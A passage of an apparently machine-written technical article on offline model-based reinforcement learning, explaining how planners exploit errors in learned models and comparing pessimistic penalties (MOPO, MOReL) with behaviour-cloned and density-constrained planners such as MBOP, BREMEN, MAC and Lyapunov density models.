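# Data-support constraints and generative trajectory planners as alternatives to pessimism

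## Why do planners exploit learned models, and what does pessimism do about it?

Offline reinforcement learning means learning to act well from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no further trials before deployment. The record, or logged data, lists states, the actions taken in them, and the resulting rewards and next states. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the behaviour policy is the rule, or mixture of rules, that produced the logged actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this approach is appealing because trial and error is expensive on a robot and dangerous in traffic or a hospital, whereas records of past behaviour often already exist.

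Some offline methods learn a policy directly, while others learn predictive models and use them to plan. The second group fits a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and often a critic, which predicts future reward from a state, an action or a whole plan. A planner then compares possible futures before acting. The dynamics model is easier to learn than the critic because every logged step includes the correct next state, whereas the log doesn't contain the future reward of a plan that nobody has followed.

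### Planning by sampling

Most planners of this kind use model-predictive control. The planner searches for the action sequence that scores best under the model over the next several steps, executes only the first action, observes the actual next state, and plans again. Replanning stops small prediction errors from accumulating over a whole episode.

Finding the exact best action sequence is rarely feasible when the model is a neural network, so planners sample candidates. The simplest method draws random action sequences, runs each through the model and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method repeats this, drawing new sequences around the best ones from the previous round. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the candidates instead of selecting the best. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) applied it to autonomous driving,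 and *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the steps. The planner adds random noise to its current best guess at the action sequence to get many variants. It runs each variant through the dynamics model and adds up the predicted rewards into a return R. It then weights each variant in proportion to exp(R/T), where T is the temperature, and takes the weighted average as the new sequence. Finally, it executes the first action, shifts the rest forward by one step and repeats the process.

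If three variants have predicted returns of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at a temperature of 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the first variant gets more than 99.99% of the weight. A prediction error changes a variant's weight as much as an equal difference in real return does. At a temperature of 1, a variant whose return the model overestimates by 3 therefore gets about 20 times the weight of an equally good variant whose return it predicts correctly.

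### How search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, all truly worth 0, using a model whose errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the highest predicted worth is about 3.2, all of it error. It would be about 1.5 with 10 plans and about 4.9 with a million. The model's predictions are unbiased across all plans, but choosing the plan with the highest prediction favours those the model overestimates. Exploitation, in this sense, means choosing a plan because a learned model or critic overestimates its worth.

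The example somewhat overstates the problem, since real plans differ in quality. If their true worth also follows a standard normal distribution, the best-looking of 1,000 plans has a predicted worth of about 4.6 and a true worth of about 2.3. That plan is still the best available choice, and searching more plans still improves the outcome. Uneven errors are a more serious problem. A learned model tends to be least accurate far from its training data, so a wider search fills the top of the ranking with plans from those regions, and past some point more search can make the chosen plan worse.

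Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this on publicly released world models, which are dynamics models that predict in the feature space of an image encoder. In one task, Wall, an agent must get through a door between two rooms. They ran the cross-entropy method with 300 candidate sequences per iteration and executed the current plan after every iteration. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. On 61 Wall problems, they compared an earlier plan that worked with a final plan that failed, and in every case the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

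The effect is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, with MPPI on Wall the worst. In the other six, the loss was 8% or less. Some of the Wall failures trace back to position labels in the training data that disagree with the images, which gave that model a fault that was unusually easy for the planner to exploit.

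In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts on the overrated plan, fails, and adds the failure to its training data. An agent limited to a fixed log can't correct its model this way, as *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) points out, so the planner will keep exploiting any model error it finds.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines formally whether a good enough model could avoid the problem. It calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies. On sufficiently large sets of policies, essentially every model is exploitable unless it reproduces the true ranking or rates all policies the same. Even a finite set of policies carries no general guarantee against exploitation. One reversed pair is enough, even if no sensible planner would ever choose between those two policies, so the theorem leaves open how much exploitation hurts performance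 in practice. It does suggest that narrowing the search is not enough by itself to prove a planner safe.

### Pessimism

The best-known remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of a plan where the learned model or critic is uncertain. Later methods followed the approach of MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020. These two use the dynamics model as a simulator to train a policy, instead of searching for a new plan at each step. But they change only the simulator's rewards or transitions, so in principle any planner can use the same correction.

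MOPO changes the reward. In place of the predicted reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, it uses

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error at that point and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if u really is an upper bound on the error, and λ is large enough, then a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its true return. Maximizing a lower bound is safe in a way that maximizing a noisy estimate is not. They also show what the safety costs. The resulting policy is at least as good as any rival, minus twice the total penalty that the rival would incur. It therefore gives up little against rivals that stay where the model is accurate, and possibly a lot against a brilliant policy that leaves the data.

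In theory the penalty should be heavy, with λ at 99 per unit of error when rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 (each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before). In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand. They train an ensemble of networks, each of which outputs a mean and a spread for the next state, and use the largest spread as u.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) end a simulated trajectory when it enters a region where the model is uncertain, whereas MOPO penalizes the policy there but lets it leave. They train four networks on the same logged data and measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the simulator sends the agent to a terminal state called HALT, where it receives a low reward forever. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition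 Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a method that ends simulated trajectories in much the same way.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a learned model without a safeguard. On three of their four simulated robots, performance could collapse after a few hundred steps of policy improvement. With the HALT state, learning was stable, and a policy's value in the learned model never rose much above its value in the real environment, as one would expect if pessimism prevents exploitation.

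If all 1,000 worthless plans have the same estimated error, pessimism doesn't change which one the planner chooses, because the penalty lowers every plan's predicted worth equally. It only makes the predictions more accurate. Pessimism improves the choice only where the uncertainty estimate distinguishes the overrated plans from the rest.

### Scores and complaints

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated tasks and fixed datasets by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*. Its locomotion tasks use simulated robots named Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For each robot, the "random" dataset comes from an untrained policy and the "medium" one from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" holds everything recorded during training up to that medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert data with worse data. Scores are normalized:

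100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A random policy thus scores 0 and an expert scores 100, though scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a return of 5,000 scores 42.5.

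The table gives normalized scores on the three medium-expert datasets. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to imitate the logged actions. MOPO builds on MBPO by adding the penalty. The MOReL column comes from Kidambi and colleagues and the rest from Yu and colleagues.

| Robot | Behaviour cloning | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
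| Hopper | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Walker2d | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |

MOPO beats MBPO on eleven of the twelve datasets that Yu and colleagues report. The exception is the Hopper row, where the log contains expert behaviour that plain imitation recovers but MOPO mostly loses. Some scores have standard deviations above 30 points, but noise does not explain a gap of 88. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes more generally that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance that is present in the data, even though good uncertainty estimates and a well-tuned penalty should yield safe improvements. MOReL scores 108.7 on the same Hopper task, which suggests that the fault lies in how MOPO estimates and penalizes uncertainty rather than in pessimism itself.

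The first of the two usual complaints is that uncertainty estimates can be wrong. Yu and colleagues concede that theirs "lacks theoretical guarantees". The spread that a network predicts reflects randomness in the environment as well as gaps in the data, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Tian and colleagues found a similar problem with other warning signs. They measured how well various scores separate plans that fail from plans that work, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block. The best of the other novelty scores computed from the model's predictions reached 0.63. The search had found plans that failed even though their predicted futures resembled the training data.

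The second complaint is that penalties can rule out good plans. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show this with a two-armed slot machine. The log covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time. Their ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the second arm as about the first, so with a big enough penalty the agent plays the first arm forever, even if the second pays out every time. They instead drop the penalty and train an agent to do well on average over all the models that fit the log. At deployment, that agent tries the unseen arm briefly, then keeps playing whichever arm is better.

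The example is fair, but it assumes that experimenting after deployment does little harm. Where a single bad action means a crash, the pessimist's choice looks much more sensible. Steier (2025) reports in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory, that no method can reliably improve a policy without extra assumptions when the data include none of the situations a better policy would visit.

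### Close to what?

The alternatives to pessimism mostly try to keep plans close to the data. "Close" has at least three meanings, and a plan can be close in one sense but not in another. For example, a dataset might contain 100 logged drives through two junctions in a row, where both exits of the first junction lead to the second. In 99 drives the driver turns left twice, and in the remaining drive the driver turns right twice.

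A new policy can stay close to the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which here are 99% left and 1% right at each junction. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which for a new policy p and a behaviour policy q is the sum over actions of p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), in nats. A policy identical to the behaviour policy scores 0, tossing a coin at a junction scores about 1.6, and always turning right scores about 4.6. The divergence is infinite if p ever takes an action that q never takes. The order of the policies also matters, since swapping p and q lowers the coin toss's score to about 0.6.

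A planner can instead stay within the support of the data, meaning the states and actions that the log covers, however rarely. It can then turn right without penalty, because somebody in the log once did. When states and actions are continuous, almost nothing in a log repeats exactly, so in practice support means the region where an estimated density exceeds some threshold.

A planner can also stay close to the distribution of whole trajectories. Measured by action probabilities, the plan "left, right" is much closer to the logged data than "right, right", at 4.6 nats against 9.2. Measured by support, the two plans are equally close. Measured by whole trajectories, "right, right" is closer, because one logged drive went right twice and none went left and then right.

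The correct verdict depends on whether the second junction is the same however the car reached it. If it is, "left, right" is safe, and excluding it prevents what Fu and colleagues call stitching, which is joining parts of different trajectories into a plan that no single one contains. If the recorded state leaves out something that matters, such as the car's lane, only the trajectory view can reveal the danger. A sequence can also fail when each of its parts looks fine. On Cube, Tian and colleagues forced every action into the range of the training data, and the final plan still failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, the same share as without this constraint.

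Three families of methods build on these ideas. Planners such as MBOP and BREMEN first imitate the behaviour policy, then search for improvements close to it. Density-constrained planners learn how probable states, actions or trajectories are under the logged data, and reject or penalize plans that are too improbable. Diffusion planners learn to generate whole trajectories like the logged ones, and use another learned function to predict return and bias sampling towards trajectories where it is high. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these, Diffuser.

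## How does a planner stay close to logged behaviour?

A planner can stay close to logged behaviour by generating only plans that resemble it. *Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) takes this approach with MBOP, a version of MPPI that adds noise to the actions of a cloned policy instead of to its previous plan.

### MBOP step by step

MBOP learns three functions from the logged data, all by ordinary supervised learning:

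- A dynamics model predicts the reward as well as the next state.
- A cloned policy predicts the logged action from the current state and the previous action.
- A value function predicts how much reward the behaviour policy went on to collect over a fixed number of steps.

Each function is an ensemble, usually of three networks that train on the same data from different random starting weights.

The value function acts as the critic. It predicts only the rewards that followed in the log, so training it doesn't require estimating what a better policy would earn. It therefore undervalues states where the behaviour policy did badly but a better policy would do well.

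At every time step, the planner builds N candidate plans (100 or 1,000 in most experiments), each H steps long. For each candidate, it does the following:

1. It picks one member of the ensemble and uses that member's policy and dynamics networks for the whole candidate.
2. At each step of the candidate, it takes the action that the cloned policy suggests and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
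3. It mixes the result with the corresponding action from the previous plan, in the proportions 1 − β to β. In most experiments β is 0.2 or 0.
4. It predicts the next state, and adds the reward that the ensemble predicts on average.
5. After the last step, it adds the ensemble's average value estimate, which gives the candidate's predicted return R.

As in MPPI, the planner then averages the candidates and executes the first action. It weights each candidate in proportion to exp(κR), where κ is the inverse of MPPI's temperature.

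This procedure doesn't penalize uncertainty, so a candidate's score doesn't drop when the networks disagree. Averaging over the ensemble smooths out the errors of single networks, but if the average is too high, the planner uses it uncorrected. A later planner, MOPP, however, discards candidates on which the model is uncertain.

The spread of MBOP's samples limits its search. Suppose the cloned policy suggests an action of 0.3 and the standard deviation σ is 0.2. About 95% of the samples then fall between −0.1 and 0.7, and a weighted average of the samples can't lie outside their range. If the model greatly overrates an action of −1, the error hardly matters, because that action is 6.5 standard deviations from the suggested one and the planner will almost never sample it.

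The limit is looser for whole plans than for single actions, because a few noisy steps can lead to a state unlike any in the log, where the cloned policy is unreliable. A short horizon helps, and Argenson and Dulac-Arnold plan only two steps ahead on some of the HalfCheetah data. Their noise level also varies widely between tasks, with a σ of 0.01 on some Hopper datasets but 0.8 or more on most Cartpole ones. Actions in these tasks run from −1 to 1, so noise with a σ of 0.8 can reach almost all of that range.

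They chose these settings by grid search for each dataset and left choosing them offline to future work. So σ is a tuned value, not an estimate of how far from the data the model can be trusted.

### Planning with and without the cloned policy

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. In Cartpole, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it, and the maximum return is 1,000. The table gives average returns for three dataset sizes, where 5,000 steps is only five episodes.

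| Planner | 5,000 steps | 25,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBOP | 803 | 792 | 834 |
| Without the cloned policy | 606 | 464 | 832 |
| Without the value function | 715 | 777 | 734 |
| Without either | 727 | 720 | 724 |
| Cloned policy alone | 229 | 351 | 567 |

MBOP does more than imitate, since the cloned policy alone scores 229 from 5,000 steps. Sampling around that mediocre policy still scores about 200 points higher than sampling without it.

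Oddly, on the two smaller datasets, a planner with neither component does better than one with only the value function. Exploitation would explain this, because the value function was trained only on states that the behaviour policy visited, and a planner that samples freely can reach other states that the value function overrates. But chance or tuning could also explain the gap, since returns vary a lot between runs (the standard deviation is 224 for the planner without the cloned policy at 5,000 steps) and the variants also differ in horizon and κ.

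Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, gives better evidence. The planner without the cloned policy used the same settings and 1,000 samples for every dataset size. Its return rose from 562 with 5,000 steps of data to 867 with 25,000 and 994 with 500,000, while MBOP's rose only from 974 to 995. More data improved the learned functions but not the search, so the planner's low return on small datasets must come mostly from errors in those functions. MBOP avoided nearly all of this shortfall by sampling near the cloned policy.

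This still doesn't prove exploitation, because an inaccurate model can lead to bad plans even when the search doesn't favour the model's errors. Proving it would require comparing the predicted and real returns of the chosen plans, and the ablation tables give only real returns.

The effect is largest on HalfCheetah. On the medium dataset, MBOP's raw return is 5,407, the cloned policy alone gets 4,242, and the planner without the cloned policy gets −427 with otherwise identical settings. Weak actions explain part of this drop if the unguided samples are centred on zero, because a σ of 0.2 is then too small to make the robot run. But weak actions alone should leave the robot roughly still, with a return near zero, because the task rewards forward speed and the penalty for such small effort is less than 100 points per episode. The robot must therefore have moved backwards, which suggests that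 errors in the learned functions led the planner to choose bad actions.

A cloned policy can help a planner even when it performs very poorly on its own. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, the cloned policy scores −6 alone and 5,135 when MBOP plans with it.

Which logged behaviour the policy imitates also matters. For Quadruped and Walker, a two-legged walking task, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold trained the cloned policy and the value function only on the better episodes. On Quadruped with 25,000 steps, keeping only the best 20% of episodes raised the return from 115 to 965. On Walker with 50,000 steps, the same filter lowered the return from 770 to 243, presumably because it left so little data.

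MBOP also handles mixed behaviour poorly because its cloned policy minimizes squared error. If half the logged drivers turn left and half turn right, the policy learns to drive straight ahead. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold acknowledge that performance suffers when the data are random or contain several distinct behaviours, and MBOP also tends to perform worse than the pessimistic method MOPO on these datasets.

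### New goals and constraints

Because MBOP plans at run time, a user can change the objective without retraining anything. The user supplies a function that scores each predicted state, and the planner adds up these scores into a second return R′. It then weights candidates in proportion to

exp(κR + κ′R′)

where κ′ sets the importance of the new objective. Setting κ to zero discards the original reward altogether, while keeping both terms lets the user add a constraint to the original task.

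Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tried both penalizing unwanted behaviour and changing the goal. They penalized the Cartpole planner for leaving one half of the track, and it stayed in that half while keeping its return above 750. They penalized Walker for raising its torso above a certain height, and it kept it below that height nearly 80% of the time with a return of 730. For Quadruped, they replaced the original reward with the goal of walking forwards, backwards, left or right.

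Argenson and Dulac-Arnold remark that the Quadruped could change direction, but that the cloned policy and the value function bias it towards moving forwards. The cloned policy seems the likelier cause, since the value estimate is part of R and should drop out when κ is zero. A policy that imitates forward walking mostly generates forward-walking candidates, and reweighting can only choose among the candidates that the planner has sampled. This narrow range of candidates protects the planner from model errors but also makes it harder to redirect. They suggest that, with enough data, one can leave the cloned policy out when pursuing new goals.

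### BREMEN: starting close instead of staying close

MBOP uses the cloned policy at every step of every plan. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) uses one only as a starting point. Its method, BREMEN, trains a policy inside the learned model and doesn't plan at run time, which makes it faster to run. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold measured 362 decisions per second on Walker for a cloned policy and 106 for MBOP with a four-step horizon. However, BREMEN must be retrained for each new objective.

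BREMEN works as follows:

1. It trains five dynamics networks on the logged data. Matsushima and colleagues assume that the reward function is known.
2. It clones the behaviour policy and uses the result as the mean of a new, Gaussian policy.
3. It runs the new policy in the learned model, choosing one of the five networks at random for each step.
4. It updates the policy to favour actions with a high advantage, which is the extra return an action brings compared with the policy's average in that state. The update must keep the average KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one below a limit δ.
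5. It repeats the last two steps T times.

The fourth step limits how far each update can move from the previous policy, not from the behaviour policy, so many small updates can add up to a large departure from the behaviour policy.

Matsushima and colleagues prove a bound on that departure. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions, which always lies between 0 and 1. For an idealized BREMEN that respects the KL limit in every state, and not just on average, the bound amounts to

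distance from the behaviour policy ≤ √(k/2) + T√(δ/2)

where k is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the behaviour policy and its clone. The first term is the error of the cloning and the second is the movement during training.

Even with a perfect clone, the bound soon becomes uninformative. At a δ of 0.01, each update adds 0.071, so after 15 updates the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. The experiments used a δ of 0.1 for HalfCheetah and 0.05 for the other robots, with 6,250 updates on each static dataset. The bound therefore passes 1 after five updates for HalfCheetah and seven for the others, and for HalfCheetah it ends up at about 1,400.

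The bound assumes the worst case, in which every update moves the policy in the same direction, so real policies will move less. But a δ of 0.05 still lets the mean of a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread move by about a third of a standard deviation per update.

The guarantee on returns is weaker still. Matsushima and colleagues use an earlier bound on how far a policy's real return can fall below its return in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no return can exceed 100. But even with a perfect clone and a model that is perfect on the logged behaviour, the bound on the shortfall is about 2,800 after a single update at a δ of 0.01, so the case for BREMEN rests on experiments.

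### What the cloned start achieves

The most useful comparison is with ME-TRPO, an earlier method that also trains a policy inside an ensemble with KL-limited updates but doesn't start from a cloned policy. The table gives raw HalfCheetah returns for three dataset sizes. BRAC, which learns without a dynamics model, explicitly penalizes KL divergence from the behaviour policy.

| Method | 1,000,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
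|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4,281 | 4,266 | 4,230 |
| BRAC | 7,192 | 2,505 | −597 |
| ME-TRPO | 1,804 | 2 | −73 |
| BREMEN | 8,055 | 6,095 | 5,823 |

ME-TRPO does worse than imitation even with a million steps of data, so an ensemble and small policy updates are not enough to make training in a learned model safe. BREMEN nearly doubles the return of imitation on the same data, and still beats imitation with a twentieth as much data. Starting from a cloned policy seems to account for most of the difference.

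Matsushima and colleagues also compared BREMEN with variants that replaced the cloned start with an explicit penalty on KL divergence from the cloned policy. These variants moved further from the behaviour policy than BREMEN did, and their model errors tended to grow more during training. A plausible reason is that a policy with a random start spends its early training in parts of the model that the data don't cover, whereas a cloned policy starts where the predictions are good. The experiment doesn't show that penalties are useless, because the variants also lacked the cloned start. Combining the two might work better than either alone.

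Starting from a cloned policy can also limit performance. On data from a random policy in Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, BREMEN scored 905 and ME-TRPO scored 2,221. Imitation alone scored 989, so BREMEN's training inside the model gained nothing. On random HalfCheetah data, however, BREMEN scored higher than ME-TRPO, with 3,627 to 2,701.

### Staying close to a better policy

A planner can stay close to a policy that offline reinforcement learning has already improved, rather than to an imitation of the behaviour policy. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) does this with a method called LOOP. A standard algorithm first learns a policy, called the actor, together with a critic. At run time, LOOP plans several steps ahead with a dynamics model and uses the critic to estimate the return after the last step.

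Their theory explains why planning might improve on following the critic. At a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that looks one step ahead can lose up to 198 times the critic's largest error. With ten steps of planning, that factor falls to about 19, because the critic's estimate applies only to what happens after the tenth step. But the planner also depends on the dynamics model, whose errors accumulate with each step. Planning therefore helps when the critic is less reliable than the model.

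Planning also creates a mismatch, because the critic has learned to evaluate the actor and the planner may behave quite differently. When LOOP was also collecting new data, it learned poorly on a walking robot if nothing limited this mismatch. Sikchi and colleagues therefore maximize predicted return subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the planner's distribution over action sequences and the actor's. The solution multiplies the actor's probability for each sequence by an exponential function of the sequence's predicted return, similar to MBOP's weighting.

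In practice, LOOP samples sequences from the actor, weights them, fits a Gaussian to the weighted samples, and repeats from that Gaussian. Repetition weakens the constraint, as it does in BREMEN. Sikchi and colleagues adapt BREMEN's proof, and their bound also grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When planning from a fixed dataset, they start only from the actor's suggestions, whereas in other settings they mix in the previous plan.

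Offline LOOP also penalizes plans when the ensemble's return estimates differ, so it is partly a pessimistic method. Its scores therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from staying close to the actor.

On the D4RL locomotion tasks, LOOP improved the normalized scores of two underlying algorithms, CRR and PLAS, by an average of 16% and 29% respectively. On the medium datasets, it raised CRR's score from 65.7 to 85.8 for Hopper but only from 41.1 to 41.5 for HalfCheetah. MBOP scores 48.8 for Hopper and 44.6 for HalfCheetah on the same datasets. Planning around a better policy, with a critic that evaluates that policy instead of the behaviour policy, can evidently help a lot, but not on every dataset.

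### Newer versions

More recent work keeps the basic idea but changes the policy that the planner searches around. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats offline planning as Bayesian inference. A policy learned from the logged data supplies the prior over actions, the learned model supplies evidence about which actions lead to high returns, and the planner combines the two into a posterior. The prior can come from behaviour cloning or from CQL, an algorithm that trains the critic to give low values to actions outside the data. A CQL prior makes the planner somewhat pessimistic before it starts searching.

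Other planners use more flexible models of behaviour. The survey *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes diffusion models that learn from expert demonstrations and then supply MPPI's initial distribution over plans. Such a model can represent a left turn and a right turn as separate options, whereas MBOP's cloned policy would average them.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this flexibility can matter. Its method, MAC, works with chunks of ten actions. It clones the behaviour policy with a flow model, a generative model that turns random noise into samples resembling the data. To act, it samples 32 chunks from the cloned policy and picks the one with the highest critic score. Like BREMEN, it uses the dynamics model only during training, to generate the 100-step trajectories from which it learns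 the critic.

MAC has no uncertainty penalty. Park and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because the model only receives chunks that resemble logged behaviour. Choosing among 32 samples limits how far the policy can depart from its clone. However wrong the critic is, no set of chunks can become more than 32 times as likely as under the clone, so the KL divergence is at most ln 32, or about 3.5 nats per chunk. BREMEN has no comparable limit. Picking the highest-rated of 32 chunks still favours chunks that the critic overrates, though less than picking from 1,000 would.

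Park and colleagues tested MAC's two main design choices on simulated manipulation tasks. On Scene, MAC succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 0% when a Gaussian clone replaced the flow model and 40% when a policy trained to follow the critic's gradient replaced choosing among samples. On a task with two cubes, the rates were 50%, 0% and 2%. The poor results for the gradient are consistent with it leading the policy towards the critic's mistakes, though Park and colleagues didn't measure that directly.

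Park and colleagues also tested FMPC, a planner that resembles a modern MBOP. It plans at run time with an action-chunk model and a value function that estimates the return of the logged behaviour. Averaged over five versions of the Scene task, FMPC succeeded 4% of the time and MAC 97%. They attribute such gaps on long tasks to planning's inability to replace a critic that has learned to combine many short pieces of behaviour. The logged returns are also a poor guide when the people or programs that produced the data weren't attempting the task.

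MAC and the other model-based methods never succeeded on the hardest navigation task, in which a simulated humanoid walks through a giant maze. A method without a dynamics model succeeded 82% of the time. Park and colleagues blame the abrupt changes in motion when the humanoid's feet touch the ground, which make the model's errors build up quickly. Sampling from a cloned policy can't correct those errors, because they affect ordinary walking as well as unusual actions.

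## Can a density model keep a planner where the data are?

MBOP and MAC stay near the logged data because they draw their candidates from a cloned policy. A planner can instead generate candidates freely and score them with a density model, usually a neural network trained on the log to estimate how probable each state and action is. Unlike a cloned policy, which only generates actions, a density model can also assign low probability to an unusual state.

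There are two ways to use it. The first adds the log-density of each step to the planning objective, so that the planner maximizes

the sum over steps of r(s, a) + α log p(s, a)

where α sets the price of improbability. The second leaves the objective alone and forbids any plan that contains a step with a density below a threshold c.

A density penalty and a density threshold behave differently when the dynamics model is badly wrong. Under the penalty, making one step ten times less probable lowers a plan's score by α ln 10, or about 2.3α. If the model overestimates the plan's reward by more than that, the planner may still choose it. A threshold rules out any plan below c, however high its predicted reward. But it treats a plan barely above c the same as one well above it, so it gives the planner no reason to prefer the safer of two permitted plans.

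### Adding log-density to the objective

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, tested the penalty on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a dynamics model on about 500,000 steps of operation under the reactor's ordinary controllers. A planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour, using the gradient of the predicted outcome to choose valve settings for the next 30 hours. Without the penalty, the planner changed the valve settings abruptly, and the simulated reactor departed from the model's prediction and exceeded its pressure limit.

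Their penalty uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove random noise from short windows of logged states and actions. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the best possible denoiser g satisfies

g(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x)

where p is the density of the noisy data. The correction g(x) − x therefore points towards more probable data. It tends to be large when x is unlike anything in the log, so they subtract α‖g(x) − x‖² from the predicted return. With this penalty, the reactor reached the new production rate in about ten hours, much faster than under the human-designed controllers.

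The length of the window matters because the model can flag "left, right" in the earlier driving example as a combination that nobody drove only if the window covers both junctions. Boney and colleagues used a five-step window for the reactor.

On HalfCheetah, with dynamics models already trained on 300 episodes, the average return of a planner using the cross-entropy method rose from 10,955 to 12,967 with the penalty, though returns varied by about 3,000 either way. The result for a gradient-based planner is clearer. It failed completely without the penalty, because its actions made the simulator unstable, and scored 12,796 with it. This fits the idea that a more efficient optimizer finds a model's errors sooner. On Cartpole the penalty made little difference, because the planner wasn't exploiting the model's errors.

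However, the size of the correction is a poor substitute for density. Suppose half the logged drivers pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half one metre to the right. A plan to drive straight at the obstacle is improbable, but the pulls towards the two groups cancel, so the ideal denoiser leaves the plan unchanged and the penalty is zero.

In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) acknowledge that denoising error doesn't measure density. They instead train a network to output an energy, which equals −log p plus an unknown constant that doesn't affect the choice of plan. They train it so that its gradient gives the right denoising correction. On the same HalfCheetah models, this version scored 13,052, too close to the autoencoder's 12,967 to show an advantage. They report a clearer benefit when a planner learns from scratch and collects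 its own data.

A newer method combines a penalty with a threshold. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, train a policy inside a learned model, as MOPO does, but base the penalty on density. From each predicted reward they subtract

λ tanh(max(τ − log p(s′, a), 0))

where s′ is the predicted next state and τ is a threshold on log-density. Steps above the threshold cost nothing. Below it, the penalty reaches 76% of its maximum at a distance of 1 nat and 99.5% at 3 nats, so a step 30 nats below the threshold costs almost the same as one 3 nats below. They chose this shape because different density models give values on very different scales, which would otherwise make the penalty hard to control.

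In a comparison of five kinds of density model within this method, the models that were better at detecting unusual data generally led to better policies when the dynamics were stable. When the dynamics were uncertain, a poor density model with a heavy penalty did better, so a more accurate density estimate doesn't always improve the policy.

Tumay and colleagues also prove a lower bound on a policy's real return. The bound falls in proportion to the error in log-density, and the proof assumes that a single limit on this error holds for every possible state and action. That assumption is demanding because a density model has no examples to learn from in regions the dataset doesn't cover. Where the true density is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite estimate can satisfy the assumption.

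### Why a threshold fails over time

A common action can lead to a state from which every continuation is rare. A threshold applied only to the current step allows that action, and by the next step the planner can no longer avoid a rare one.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that planning further ahead helps only up to a point. Its example is an agent that moves along a number line, starting at 0 and earning reward for moving right. Suppose it plans ten steps ahead. The log contains a path from 0 to −10, where the agent can stay put, and another from 0 to 10. Each move along either path has a probability of about 0.045, and so does staying at −10. At 10, however, the log spreads the same probability over a great many actions, so each one is very rare.

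A planner with a threshold of 0.04 finds ten permitted moves to the right and takes the first. From there on, the log contains only moves to the right, and the agent ends up at 10, where every action is below the threshold. The planner fails even though it has the true dynamics and densities. A longer horizon would solve this problem, but for any horizon there is a dataset with a path just long enough to cause the same failure.

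### The Lyapunov density model

Kang and colleagues replace the density with a function G(s, a) that also takes account of what can happen afterwards. They adapt it from the Lyapunov functions of control theory, which assign each state an energy that a suitable action can always keep from rising. If P is the density of the logged data and f(s, a) is the next state, G must meet two conditions:

1. After any state and action, there is a next action a′ for which G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
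2. For every state and action, G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

Suppose the planner takes only actions for which G is at most −log c. The second condition guarantees that each such action has density at least c. The first guarantees that the next state also has an action for which G is at most −log c. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent can keep the density at or above c forever.

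Many functions meet both conditions, and some are needlessly strict. The one that leaves the planner the most freedom is

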